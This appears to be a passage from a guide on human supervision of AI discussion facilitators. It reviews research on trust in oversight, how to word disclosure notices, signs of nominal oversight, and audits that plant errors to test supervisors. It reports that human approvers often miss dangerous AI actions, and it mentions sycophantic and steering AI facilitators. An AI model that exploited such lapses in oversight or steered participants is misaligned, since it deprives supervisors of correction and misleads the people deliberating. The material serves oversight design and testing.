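Ruth's intervention would surprise the residents less if they knew that a person was supervising the AI. Organisers may also hope that mentioning a supervisor will reassure people who distrust AI. The evidence for this is mixed, and most of it comes from people reading alone about a loan, a care plan or a social media post. No study seems to have compared trust between live groups told that a human supervises their AI facilitator and live groups told nothing.

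### What people expect before they join

AI facilitation puts some people off before they have tried it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany, using quotas to make the sample representative. Each person read descriptions of six facilitation tasks from a list of 12, with three randomly assigned to "AI tools" and three to "human moderators". One task, in English translation, was to "maintain respect and balance in conversations by flagging disruptive behavior". After each description, people said how interested they would be in joining such a session and how good they expected it to be.

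When humans did the task, 47.4% of the answers showed interest in taking part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share expecting good quality was also lower with AI, at 47.5% compared with 56.9% with humans. The quality score combined five statements, only one of which was "I trust this process", so it does not measure trust separately.

These differences are modest, at about 0.3 points each on a seven-point scale. That is 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). But the gap in interest varied a lot between people. It grew by 0.13 points for each extra point on a scale of perceived AI risks, so it would nearly disappear among people who rated the risks two points below average and nearly double among those two points above. A council that advertises an AI-run panel may therefore recruit residents who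 are more comfortable with AI than their neighbours are.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked people why they were not interested. Of the 761 who had rejected at least one AI session, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. A human supervisor might help with both complaints, though someone who wants a human to lead the discussion may not be satisfied with one who only watches. They also report that people were especially wary of AI that summarises and organises arguments, but rated AI about the same as humans for fact-checking. If so, promising that a person will check the summaries would address a more common worry than promising that a person will check the facts.

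The survey asked about hypothetical sessions and showed people the AI and human versions one after the other, which may have made the difference matter more to them than it would in a real invitation. The survey measured the reluctance that organisers hope oversight will reduce, but it did not test the effect of oversight, because none of the descriptions combined an AI with a human supervisor.

### What people think after using one

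People who have used an AI facilitator are more positive. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the Stanford platform's ratings matched those for human moderators on whether "participating in the small group discussion was valuable" and whether the group had considered opposing arguments. It also reports that participants who used the Habermas Machine usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The machine's developers wrote this review, so they have an interest in the second finding.

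Participants also seem to prefer an AI whose messages everyone can see. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, people rated the AI higher on all eight questions when it wrote to the whole group instead of to each member privately. The largest difference, 0.44 standard deviations, was in how much the AI felt like a collaborator. The two versions helped groups equally often, so better results do not explain the preference. People may like knowing what the AI is telling everyone else, but the experiment did not test this.

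A good rating doesn't mean the AI deserves trust. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, people who cared more about the outcome more often preferred a facilitator, despite its steering.

The German survey and these ratings can both be right. Everyone who rated an AI facilitator had already agreed to take part in a study, usually for pay. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that real deliberation is voluntary, so people who dislike the idea of AI can decline and never find out whether they would have changed their minds. Organisers should therefore mention the supervisor in the invitation as well as at the start of the session, because the most sceptical people will have declined before the session begins.

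### Experiments that mentioned a human

Naomi Aoki's *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021) reports an early online experiment on care plans that AI helps to prepare. People trusted the AI more when they were assured that humans were still involved in the decisions. However, a professional who can overrule an AI on one person's care plan is doing a more familiar job than a supervisor who watches an AI run a meeting.

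Studies of content moderation found less benefit. For *When AI moderates online content* (2022), Molina and Sundar told 676 Americans that they were helping to test a new moderation system. Each person saw a social media post and learned whether an AI, a human or both had flagged it as hate speech or a sign of suicidal thoughts. Some could also see the words the system looked for, and some could suggest their own.

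Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that, on average, people trusted the AI as much as human moderators. They trusted it more if the mention of AI made them think of accuracy and objectivity, and less if it made them think of a machine's inability to judge nuance. People who added their own words to the AI's list trusted the AI as much as they trusted a human editor.

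Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, showed 478 people decisions to remove hate speech. An AI, a human or both together had made each decision, and some decisions came with an explanation. People trusted and accepted the decisions about equally, whoever had made them. When there was an explanation, they trusted joint decisions more than purely human ones if the hate speech was about Muslims, but not if it was about gay people. That comparison doesn't show whether adding a human to an AI increases trust, which is what an organiser wants to know.

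*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested oversight more directly. In the study, 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional bank customer whose loan application had been rejected. The process was fully automated in some versions, while in others a bank employee reviewed the case if the software's confidence in its decision was low. The study also varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether Kim could contest the decision, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

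Mentioning the employee did not detectably change how fair people thought the process was (p = 0.95), for either loan. The right to contest the decision made a large difference. An explanation made people think the bank had informed Kim more fairly, but did not clearly change their overall view of the procedure.

Participants' comments suggest why the employee may not have helped. Of the 267 participants, 75 wanted more human involvement, whether or not their version already had some. But 39 said that software helped to remove human bias, and in an exploratory analysis people rated the process slightly less consistent and more biased when it included the employee. A human can therefore reassure some participants while making others worry about bias. Organisers could address that worry by telling participants that the supervisor has no stake in the decision and must explain every override.

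Neither Wang and Kim nor Yurrita and colleagues had enough participants to rule out a small benefit. Yurrita and colleagues split 267 people between two conditions, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of oversight of roughly −0.24 to +0.24 standard deviations. Wang and Kim's comparisons were about as precise. The reluctance in the German survey was 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations, so even if a supervisor removed all of it, experiments this small might not detect the change.

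### Whether the human decides or only watches

More recent work suggests people care about what the human does. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people to read about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI evaluated a property and a warning letter went out automatically. In the other, a civil servant looked at the AI's output and decided whether to send the letter.

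This time the human made a large difference. People thought the process with a civil servant was more competent and honest than the AI alone, and rated its fairness 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also rated it as more caring towards the people affected, although the average was still below the neutral point of zero (−0.49, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone).

Yurrita and colleagues think the result differs from the loan experiment because the civil servant made every final decision, while the bank employee only checked doubtful cases. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Residents cannot choose another city government the way customers can choose another bank, and the questions about the decision-maker were different. Neither experiment randomly assigned whether participants read about a human who made the decisions or one who only monitored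 them.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) offers some further support. In its experiment, people judged comments with different labels for who had written them. The table shows their average trust in the commenter.

| Label | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 |
| Human + AI | 3.39 |
| AI + Human | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.93 |
| No source given | 2.83 |

Adding a human to the AI label raised trust by only 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. Naming the human first raised it by 0.46. If readers took the first name to mean the main author, they trusted a human with AI help much more than an AI with human help. Comments without a source were trusted no more than those labelled AI, so hiding the AI's role would not have raised trust.

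By analogy, "a human supervises this discussion" may reassure people less than "Ruth approves every summary before you vote", because in the second, the supervisor has a decision to make. The library council should promise this only if it is true. An organiser with one supervisor watching three panels cannot claim that the supervisor approves every message.

Participants' trust can also depend on who the overseer is. In *Ties of Trust* (2025), people judged the accuracy of an LLM's analysis of political speeches. Their trust rose when they learned that humans had checked the analysis, but not when the checkers were data journalists. One participant objected that "people cannot judge fully objectively". On the library panel, a supervisor who works for the council may worry residents who think the council has already decided on Sunday closures.

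People also care whether anyone can undo what an AI does. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked people in the United Kingdom about AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that emphasised efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel they had less control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply when the description stressed that people could not understand or challenge the AI's decisions, or could not easily return to human administration. These results suggest that organisers should tell participants what they can reverse as well as who is watching, though the experiment did not test whether a working override would restore the lost trust.

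| What people read about | The human's role | Effect of mentioning the human |
|---|---|---|
| Care plans (Aoki) | Remains in the decision loop | Trust rose |
| Removal of hate speech (Wang and Kim) | Decides jointly with the AI | No clear difference |
| A rejected loan (Yurrita and colleagues) | Reviews doubtful cases | No clear difference in fairness |
| Illegal holiday rentals (Yurrita and colleagues) | Makes the final decision | Large rise in perceived competence and honesty |
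| Analysis of political speeches (*Ties of Trust*) | Checks the analysis | Trust rose, but not if the checkers were data journalists |
| Labelled comments (*Label Over Logic?*) | Writes with the AI | Trust rose mainly if the label named the human first |

In all of these experiments, people learned about the human from a description or a label. Participants in a supervised session can also see whether the supervisor answers a question or corrects a summary, and the evidence on trust after a takeover suggests that this can change their view. If the supervisor never appears, participants have only what they were told, so Ruth could introduce herself at the start and answer one question, which would also show that the call button works.

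### Winning, losing and having a say

How people judge a process depends partly on whether they got what they wanted. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023) reports research from Radboud University showing that people readily accept an algorithm's decisions if they expect to benefit. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) found a similar preference for favourable outcomes, and no clear benefit from having a human check every decision. Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional customer partly to reduce this outcome bias.

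If the library panel recommends Sunday closing, the residents who wanted it may praise Ruth's supervision and those who opposed it may complain, even though she treated everyone alike. Organisers who want to measure trust in the oversight should therefore ask about it before and after the vote. A large drop only among those who lost the vote would probably reflect the result more than Ruth's supervision.

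The effect of the stakes is less clear. People in the loan experiment agreed that a house loan was more serious than a holiday loan, but oversight made no difference for either. How debatable the decision is may matter more. Eponymous Pickle's *Trust in Online Content Moderation Depends on Moderator* (2022) describes a Cornell experiment in which nearly 400 people used a social media site for two days. They were more likely to question a moderation decision if an AI had made it, but only when the harassment was ambiguous. In a discussion, participants may accept an AI that stops someone shouting threats but want a human to decide whether a sarcastic remark was an insult.

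Giving people a say has had more consistent effects than mentioning a supervisor. In the loan experiment, people thought the process was fairer if the applicant could submit objections and new information, or ask a different human to decide again. Both kinds of appeal improved perceived fairness by about the same amount. Molina and Sundar's participants trusted the AI more when they could help it by suggesting words. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) indicates that the effect of user feedback depends on how subjective the task is, so organisers may not see the same gain in every setting.

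But an appeal does not make people feel fully heard. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave Kim's opportunity to express a view an average rating of −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 with a chance to object and −0.65 with a new human reviewer. Filing an objection after a rejection is a weak form of participation. The residents on the library panel can participate more fully by correcting a summary before it affects the decision, and organisers can make this possible with or without a supervisor present.

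### Trusting less but relying just as much

A notice may change what people say about an AI without changing how much they rely on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people got advice from a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users and agrees too readily. Each person saw no label, a plain statement that they were dealing with an AI, or one of two stronger warnings, about the AI's sycophancy or its possible effects.

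The plain statement had no measurable effect. Both warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the AI's morals and competence, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. People still felt just as understood and cared for.

This experiment tested warnings about an AI rather than reassurance about a supervisor, and each person talked to the AI alone. Still, it gives organisers a reason not to rely on a notice to protect participants. Residents who read that the AI sometimes leaves out objections may believe the notice and still accept the AI's next summary. A reassuring notice could likewise raise trust scores without making anyone rely on the process more.

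Telling participants about human oversight can also make them trust the facilitator more than they should. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes research in which human involvement made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. Telling participants that a human is overseeing the facilitator is therefore not evidence that the oversight is effective.

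Organisers should give every participant the same notice about the oversight. In its coverage of Molina and Sundar's study, Penn State suggests that a system could emphasise human involvement to people who think badly of machines, and the AI's accuracy to people who think well of them. This might raise trust in both groups, but on a library panel it would mean giving neighbours different accounts of the same session according to what each would like to hear, and neither account would make their trust more warranted.

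### Whether people speak less freely when a human is watching

Telling participants that a person supervises the AI may make them less open. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and tried less to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more open.

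A later experiment found less of a difference. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had 98 people chat with a person, whom some believed to be a chatbot. People who talked about their feelings benefited about equally whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a person. This suggests that a human listener need not spoil a personal conversation. It does not contradict the earlier result, since the main question was how people felt afterwards.

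Neither experiment involved an AI that runs a conversation while a human watches. Participants in a group chat also have several human listeners already. A resident who doesn't mind telling five neighbours that she works on Saturdays probably won't mind Ruth reading it too, but she may worry more about a supervisor who works for her landlord or employer.

The risk is greater in private conversations with the AI. Adri interviews each party alone, and Spritz asks group members privately for their side of a disagreement. A participant might tell the AI that he is afraid of the other party, or reveal his lowest acceptable offer, because he assumes no person will read it. If he knows a human mediator can read it, he may leave it out. The mediator then loses information that could have helped protect the participant.

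Organisers can limit what the supervisor sees instead of hiding the supervisor. For example, Ruth could read the group chat freely but open a private conversation only if the participant calls her or the software detects a threat. The screen could show when she is reading it. With this limited access, she would notice some problems later and miss threats that the software did not detect. Safety may justify full access in a mediation between former partners, but probably not in a library panel. Researchers have not tested any of these options with AI facilitators.

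Participants may also behave better when they know someone is watching. A resident who would insult a neighbour in front of a machine might hesitate in front of Ruth. This could prevent abuse, but it could also make people too polite to disagree. The experiments on disclosure don't show which effect is more likely in a group.

### Why organisers should not hide the supervisor

If people talk more freely to a machine, an organiser who doesn't mention the human supervisor gains their openness by withholding a fact that would have changed what they said. The supervision is also unlikely to stay secret, because the supervisor's first takeover reveals it. When Ruth tells the residents who she is, they will realise that she has been reading their messages. A resident who had confided in the AI would find this out in the middle of a quarrel, just when Ruth most needs that resident's cooperation.

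People can react badly when they are unsure who has been writing to them, as Koko, an online peer-support service, found in 2023. Its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help provide mental health support to about 4,000 people. The AI drafted replies, which volunteers could edit before sending. Morris said that recipients rated these messages higher than purely human ones, and that replies took half as long. But he said the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt empty. Koko withdrew the feature.

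Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without their consent. Morris replied that they had misunderstood, and that the feature was optional and everyone knew about it while it was running. But his earlier account of people learning about the machine had suggested that some of them did not know. Koko did not publish a controlled study, so his claims about ratings and disappointment are weak evidence of how disclosure affects trust. The public reaction is better evidence of how unclear disclosure can damage an organisation's reputation.

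A concealed supervisor is a human working behind an AI, the reverse of the arrangement Koko's critics objected to. People might mind this less, because many want a human involved, or more, because a human can recognise them, gossip about them or work for the other side. Either way, they would have chosen their words without knowing that the supervisor was reading them.

An organiser who discloses the oversight can still mislead people by describing it vaguely. "Humans may review conversations for quality" could mean that an engineer reads one chat in a thousand next month, or that Ruth is reading this one now. Participants who can't tell which is meant may expect help when no one is watching, or privacy when someone is.

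### What a notice should say

A good notice lets participants predict what the supervisor will do. It should name the person, describe what they can see and do, and explain when they will step in and how to reach them. The library council could write this:

> An AI runs this discussion. Ruth, an independent mediator, supervises it and two other panels at the same time. She can read the group chat, block the AI's messages or take over. She will take over at once if anyone makes a threat, and she may do so if the AI repeats a mistake or a quarrel continues after a break. She sees what you tell the AI privately only if you call her or the software detects a threat. You can press "Call Ruth" to reach her without telling the group. You can correct anything the AI says about your views. Ruth approves the final summary before you vote.

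Nobody has tested a complete notice of this kind. The table shows what researchers have tested about each part, mostly in other settings.

| Part of the notice | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| An AI runs the discussion | Tested: mentioning AI reduced interest in joining (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch), but a plain label changed little in one-to-one chats (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*) |
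| Who supervises it | Partly tested: checks by humans raised trust, but not if the checkers were data journalists (*Ties of Trust*) |
| How many sessions they cover | Not tested |
| What they can see | Partly tested: people disclosed more to an interviewer they thought was a computer (Lucas and colleagues) |
| What they decide | Partly tested: a human who made the final decision improved ratings (Yurrita and colleagues) |
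| When they step in | Not tested |
| How to call them | Not tested, though a right to contest a loan decision improved perceived fairness (Yurrita and colleagues) |
| How to correct the AI | Partly tested: suggesting words to a moderation AI increased trust (Penn State) |

Organisers should still include some of the untested parts, because participants need them to judge the oversight correctly. Residents may trust the arrangement less when they learn that Ruth covers three panels. If so, they trusted it too much before, since she might be busy when they call. A realistic waiting time from trial sessions would be useful for the same reason.

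Participants also need different parts of the notice at different times. The invitation should say that an AI will run the panel and that Ruth will supervise it, because some people will use this to decide whether to come. The rest can wait until the session begins. The sentence about private messages should also appear in the private chat, where a resident is about to type something she may not want a person to read. Long notices are easy to skip, so the organiser could link to the conditions for a takeover instead of listing them on the first screen.

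A few survey questions can show whether people understood the notice. Alsobay and colleagues ended their survey by asking participants whether they had worked with no facilitator, a human or an AI. An organiser could similarly ask whether a human was watching, whether that person could read private messages, and how to call them. If many residents think that nobody could see their private messages, although Ruth could, the council should rewrite the notice before the next panel, even if everyone says they trusted the process.

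It is much harder to find out whether mentioning Ruth brings in more people. The council could randomly send each person one of two versions of the invitation, with or without a sentence about her. Suppose 40% of people would accept without the sentence and 47.4% with it, which would close the whole gap in the German survey. Detecting this reliably would require about 700 invitations of each version. If the sentence closed only half of the gap, the test would require about 2,800 of each. Acceptance rates for real panels can be far lower, and detecting the same proportional increase as in the first example, but from 4% to 4.74%, would require about 12,000 of each. A single library panel could not run a test this large, but councils that recruit in the same way could combine their results.

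## Checking that the oversight works and deserves trust

A notice about Ruth could raise the residents' trust even if she never caught a mistake, because they can see her name and the call button but not what she misses. Organisers need to check how often a human steps in when a session needs one, and whether participants' trust matches that rate. Nobody seems to have published such a check of an AI facilitator, so most of the evidence here comes from government, education and software development.

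### Trust that the supervisor has not earned

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI, DocBot, to write treatment plans. One hospital follows the plans automatically, while the other has doctors review them. Many patients would probably prefer the second hospital and trust it more, but the doctors' review could make their treatment worse. Suppose DocBot is right for 90% of patients and doctors working alone are right for 80%. If the reviewing doctors fixed half of DocBot's wrong plans but spoiled a tenth of its right ones, the second hospital's accuracy would fall to 86% (90 − 9 + 5).

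In-Mind cites research in which people felt more comfortable with AI decisions when a human took part. People may expect the human to catch errors, explain the decision, change it if they object, or take responsibility for it. Even a human with a purely symbolic role can make an AI feel more familiar, much as a picture of a credit card can make paying by phone feel more familiar.

The research on accuracy is less encouraging. A review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which In-Mind cites, pooled many experiments on people working with AI. According to the summary in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in decision-making tasks.

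In-Mind probably overstates how reliably a human's involvement raises trust, since mentioning a human made no clear difference in some of the experiments described earlier. Its warning still applies where trust does rise. So if residents trust the panel because they think Ruth can explain a summary, reverse it and answer for it, the council should check whether she can.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

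*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the policies all assume, without evidence, that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

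Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people can't oversee algorithms effectively. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk-scoring algorithms, typically to detain people the algorithms would have released. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's advice sometimes made people trust the advice more even when it was wrong.

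Green also argues that oversight shields the people who chose the algorithm from blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the system's vendors and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A council could similarly praise its AI when panels go well and blame Ruth when they don't.

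Green considers even perfect supervision insufficient, because it can make an unjust use of an algorithm look respectable. For example, if the council had already decided to close the library on Sundays, accurate summaries would only make a sham consultation more convincing.

The doubts about people's ability apply only partly to AI facilitators. Ruth can compare a summary with what six residents wrote, whereas a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend. The doubts apply more fully to silent residents and to steering, which are harder for her to check. Green also reports an exception, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

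Green would require a government agency to publish evidence that people can oversee an algorithm, and to get approval from the public or an elected body, before using it. Green suggests testing the oversight on ordinary volunteers first, then on the professionals who will do the job. A council could run both tests in practice panels and publish the results before the first real panel.

### Giving supervisors a fair chance

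Supporters of oversight can reply that it often fails because organisations set it up badly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that supervisors need timely information and the ability to notice and interpret it. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible way to intervene at that moment. Green accepts that better design may help, but doubts that it can solve the whole problem.

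Training is the most disputed remedy. Green points out that it reduces but does not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of AI also erodes the skills needed to supervise it, so they recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI. Ruth, for example, could run one panel in ten herself.

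She could also list everyone who objected before she opens the AI's summary. According to research cited in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), making people commit to a judgement first can reduce over-reliance, but it also tends to make them like the system less. *Usable Is Not Enough* itself tested an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature that made users check its work at set points. Even so, 22 of the 63 users reported high trust in summaries that nobody had checked. Supervisors who find a system pleasant to use may not be checking it properly.

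Time and authority are easier to provide, because an organiser can assign supervisors fewer panels and supply a working stop button. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that people disagree about what the AI Act's requirements for supervisors entail. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing reviewers' power directly, including whether they could change outcomes.

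### Signs of nominal oversight

Oversight is nominal when a supervisor is present but has little effect. This can happen in several ways, and each leaves traces in the session records.

**Approving by habit.** Users of Claude Code, an AI programming tool, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so they do scrutinise some things. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate proves little unless the organiser also knows the AI's error rate. Suppose 5% of an AI facilitator's drafts are wrong. There is a 13% chance that none of 40 drafts in a row is wrong, so a supervisor who approves all 40 may still be checking them properly. For 100 in a row, the chance is only 0.6%. Very quick approval is another sign of habit. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word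 summary takes 25 seconds to read, so someone who approves it in five seconds has not read it all.

People are bad at watching passively for long periods, especially when a system is usually right. To detect fading attention, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, and whether the supervisor stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. An organiser could compare these signs in the first and last hours of a shift.

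Even a diligent supervisor may have too many sessions to oversee and, with five panels, never reach the fifth in time. If so, the records will show alerts waiting longer and more problems missed at busy times.

A supervisor may have no real power to stop the AI because the stop button works too slowly or a manager reverses every override. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, recommends regular drills that time how long a stop takes. In a panel, the drill should measure the time until the AI's last message appears, including private messages.

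One sign that supervisors are blamed for things they can't control is that they are named in incident reports as the cause even when no alert reached them or the stop button failed. Another is that every incident leads to a reprimand or more training, and none to a change in the software or the number of panels each supervisor oversees.

These signs can mislead. Ruth may approve a summary quickly because she watched the AI write it, and a tired supervisor may have had an easy last hour. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people game any measure that becomes a target. If the council rewarded Ruth for overriding the AI often, she could block more good messages. The council should therefore treat the records as a reason to look more closely at the sessions and should not use them to set anyone's pay.

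### Auditing a thousand sessions

Supervisors' own records show what they did but not what they missed. An audit must therefore include sessions in which nobody stepped in.

Suppose several councils have run 1,000 sessions, and supervisors took over in 60. Reviewers read all 60 and judge that 42 needed a human. They then read a random 200 of the other 940 and find six that needed a human but did not get one. That is 3% of the sample, which suggests that supervisors missed about 28 such sessions among the 940.

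| | Needed a human | Did not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor took over | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Supervisor did not take over | about 28 | about 912 | 940 |
| Total | about 70 | about 930 | 1,000 |

Supervisors therefore took over in about 60% of the sessions that needed it (42 out of 70). If the councils had examined only the takeovers, they would have learned that 70% were necessary, but they would not have found the 28 sessions in which supervisors should have taken over and didn't.

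The 60% is a rough estimate. With six misses in a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%. The supervisors could therefore have missed from 10 to 60 sessions, which means they caught between roughly 40% and 80% of the sessions that needed a supervisor.

Finding no missed sessions in a sample of 200 would still leave some doubt. If 1.5% of the 940 sessions had needed a human, the sample would have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.985²⁰⁰). Supervisors would then have missed about 14 sessions, and might have caught only 75% of the sessions that needed them.

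Reviewers can find more misses with the same effort by concentrating on suspicious sessions, such as those where the supervisor dismissed an alert. But they must then weight each group's results by its size. Suppose there were 140 suspicious sessions and 800 others, and reviewers read 100 of each. If they found ten misses in the first group and one in the second, they would estimate 14 + 8 = 22 missed sessions overall. Treating the 200 as one random sample would give 52.

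The reviewers' mistakes matter too, because so few sessions need a human. If they wrongly flagged 2% of healthy sessions, about four of the six apparent misses would be false. A second reviewer should therefore judge the flagged sessions and some of the others without seeing the first reviewer's verdict, and both should use the written conditions for a takeover. For sessions with a takeover, they should see only the record up to that moment, mixed with extracts from other sessions, so that they don't know what the supervisor did.

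Reviewers should also record whether an alert reached the supervisor. Suppose the software flags 80% of the sessions that need a human, and supervisors take over in 75% of those. The combined catch rate is 60%, as in the audit. If supervisors rely entirely on alerts, they could catch only 80% even if they acted on every alert correctly, so the council would need better alerts as well as better supervisors.

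*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar end-to-end measure for companies where AI monitors check the work of AI agents and pass problems to people. According to the paper, nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers who receive those problems.

### Planting known errors

An audit may take months to reveal that a supervisor has stopped paying attention, because problems are rare. A quicker test is to plant errors and see whether the supervisor catches them. If they miss several, the organiser can give them a break, a different task or more training.

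Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 13.6% blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, though part of the drop may be because people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner.

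An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six that it missed, so combining the two would have raised the total from 937 to 943. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most manual approvals, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so the very low figure may not apply to a mediator who cares about the panel. The result is still a good reason to measure what a supervisor catches that the software misses, as well as what they catch working alone.

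Experts do better but still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. The experts often noticed an error but did not act on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and in 17% when it was right.

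A supervisor with those detection rates would help only if the AI is wrong often enough. In the earlier example, 95% of messages are worth +2 and 5% are worth −4. A supervisor who blocked 44% of the harmful messages and 10% of the good ones would make the group worse off by 0.10 per message. If 30% of messages were harmful, the same supervisor would make the group better off by 0.39 per message. A test should therefore mix planted errors with correct drafts, and count wrongly blocked drafts as well as missed errors.

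For the library panels, the council could test Ruth by planting errors in summaries she checks. One summary might leave out an objection, and another might turn Amina and Tom's condition into a preference. The software would record whether she approved the altered summary, but never send it to the residents. It would then show her the real draft, so that she still checks the version they receive. Altered summaries cannot test whether she notices a quarrel, so the council would also need to show her recorded or staged panels when someone else can cover her real ones.

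A small test gives only a rough estimate of how well one person catches errors. If Ruth catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from 46% to 88%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. Frequent planted errors may also make supervisors more alert than usual, which improves the supervision but makes the score too high. The council should tell supervisors that it runs such tests, but not when.

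### Measuring trust alongside

A single question about trust would mix up the AI, Ruth and the council. The survey could instead ask residents how far they agree with three statements:

- I would rely on the AI to summarise what I said.
- I would rely on the supervisor to step in if the panel needed her.
- I would rely on this process for a decision that affects me.

The council could also ask residents for a number: "Out of ten panels that needed a person to take over, in how many do you think the supervisor would do so?" It can compare the answers directly with the audit. If the audit figure is six, an average answer of nine means residents expect too much of the supervision, and an average of three means they expect too little. Some people will guess carelessly, but an agreement scale offers no comparable way to tell whether trust is too high.

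Yasseri and colleagues recommend connecting the trust people report to what they do. The council could count how often residents open the original messages, correct a summary or call Ruth, especially when the audit later finds the summary was wrong.

To measure the effect of the notice itself, the council needs a comparison group that doesn't receive it. The council shouldn't hide a supervisor from anyone, so the comparison panels should have no live supervisor. With no one supervising, they should discuss something harmless, such as a name for the library's new reading room. The council would randomly assign people to panels with or without a supervisor, give every panel the same topic, and tell everyone that an AI was running the discussion. It would ask participants about the AI and the process just after the welcome and again at the end. A difference between the groups at the start would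 show the effect of the notice, while later changes would also reflect the discussion.

The council should check what happened as well as what people felt. It can compare the panels' decisions to look for steering. It can also measure each member's share of the speaking time to see whether quiet people contributed more, something participants in the charity experiment misjudged.

Members of a group tend to answer alike because they took part in the same discussion, so each extra member adds less information than a person from a new group would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between members' answers. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.4, so 400 people provide about as much information as 286 people who answered independently.

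If half of the 400 had a supervisor, the margin of error for the difference in trust would be about 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 if their answers were independent. The answers given before the discussion would be nearly independent, so the test of the notice would lose very little precision. Panels with the same supervisor may also resemble each other, so the council should include several supervisors, not just Ruth.

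If residents do expect too much, the council can improve the supervision and also put the audit result in the notice: "Last year, our supervisors took over in about six of every ten panels that needed it." Some residents may then trust the process less. If the next groups' guesses move from nine towards six, they have understood the notice, but if not, a supervisor's mere presence probably still reassures people.
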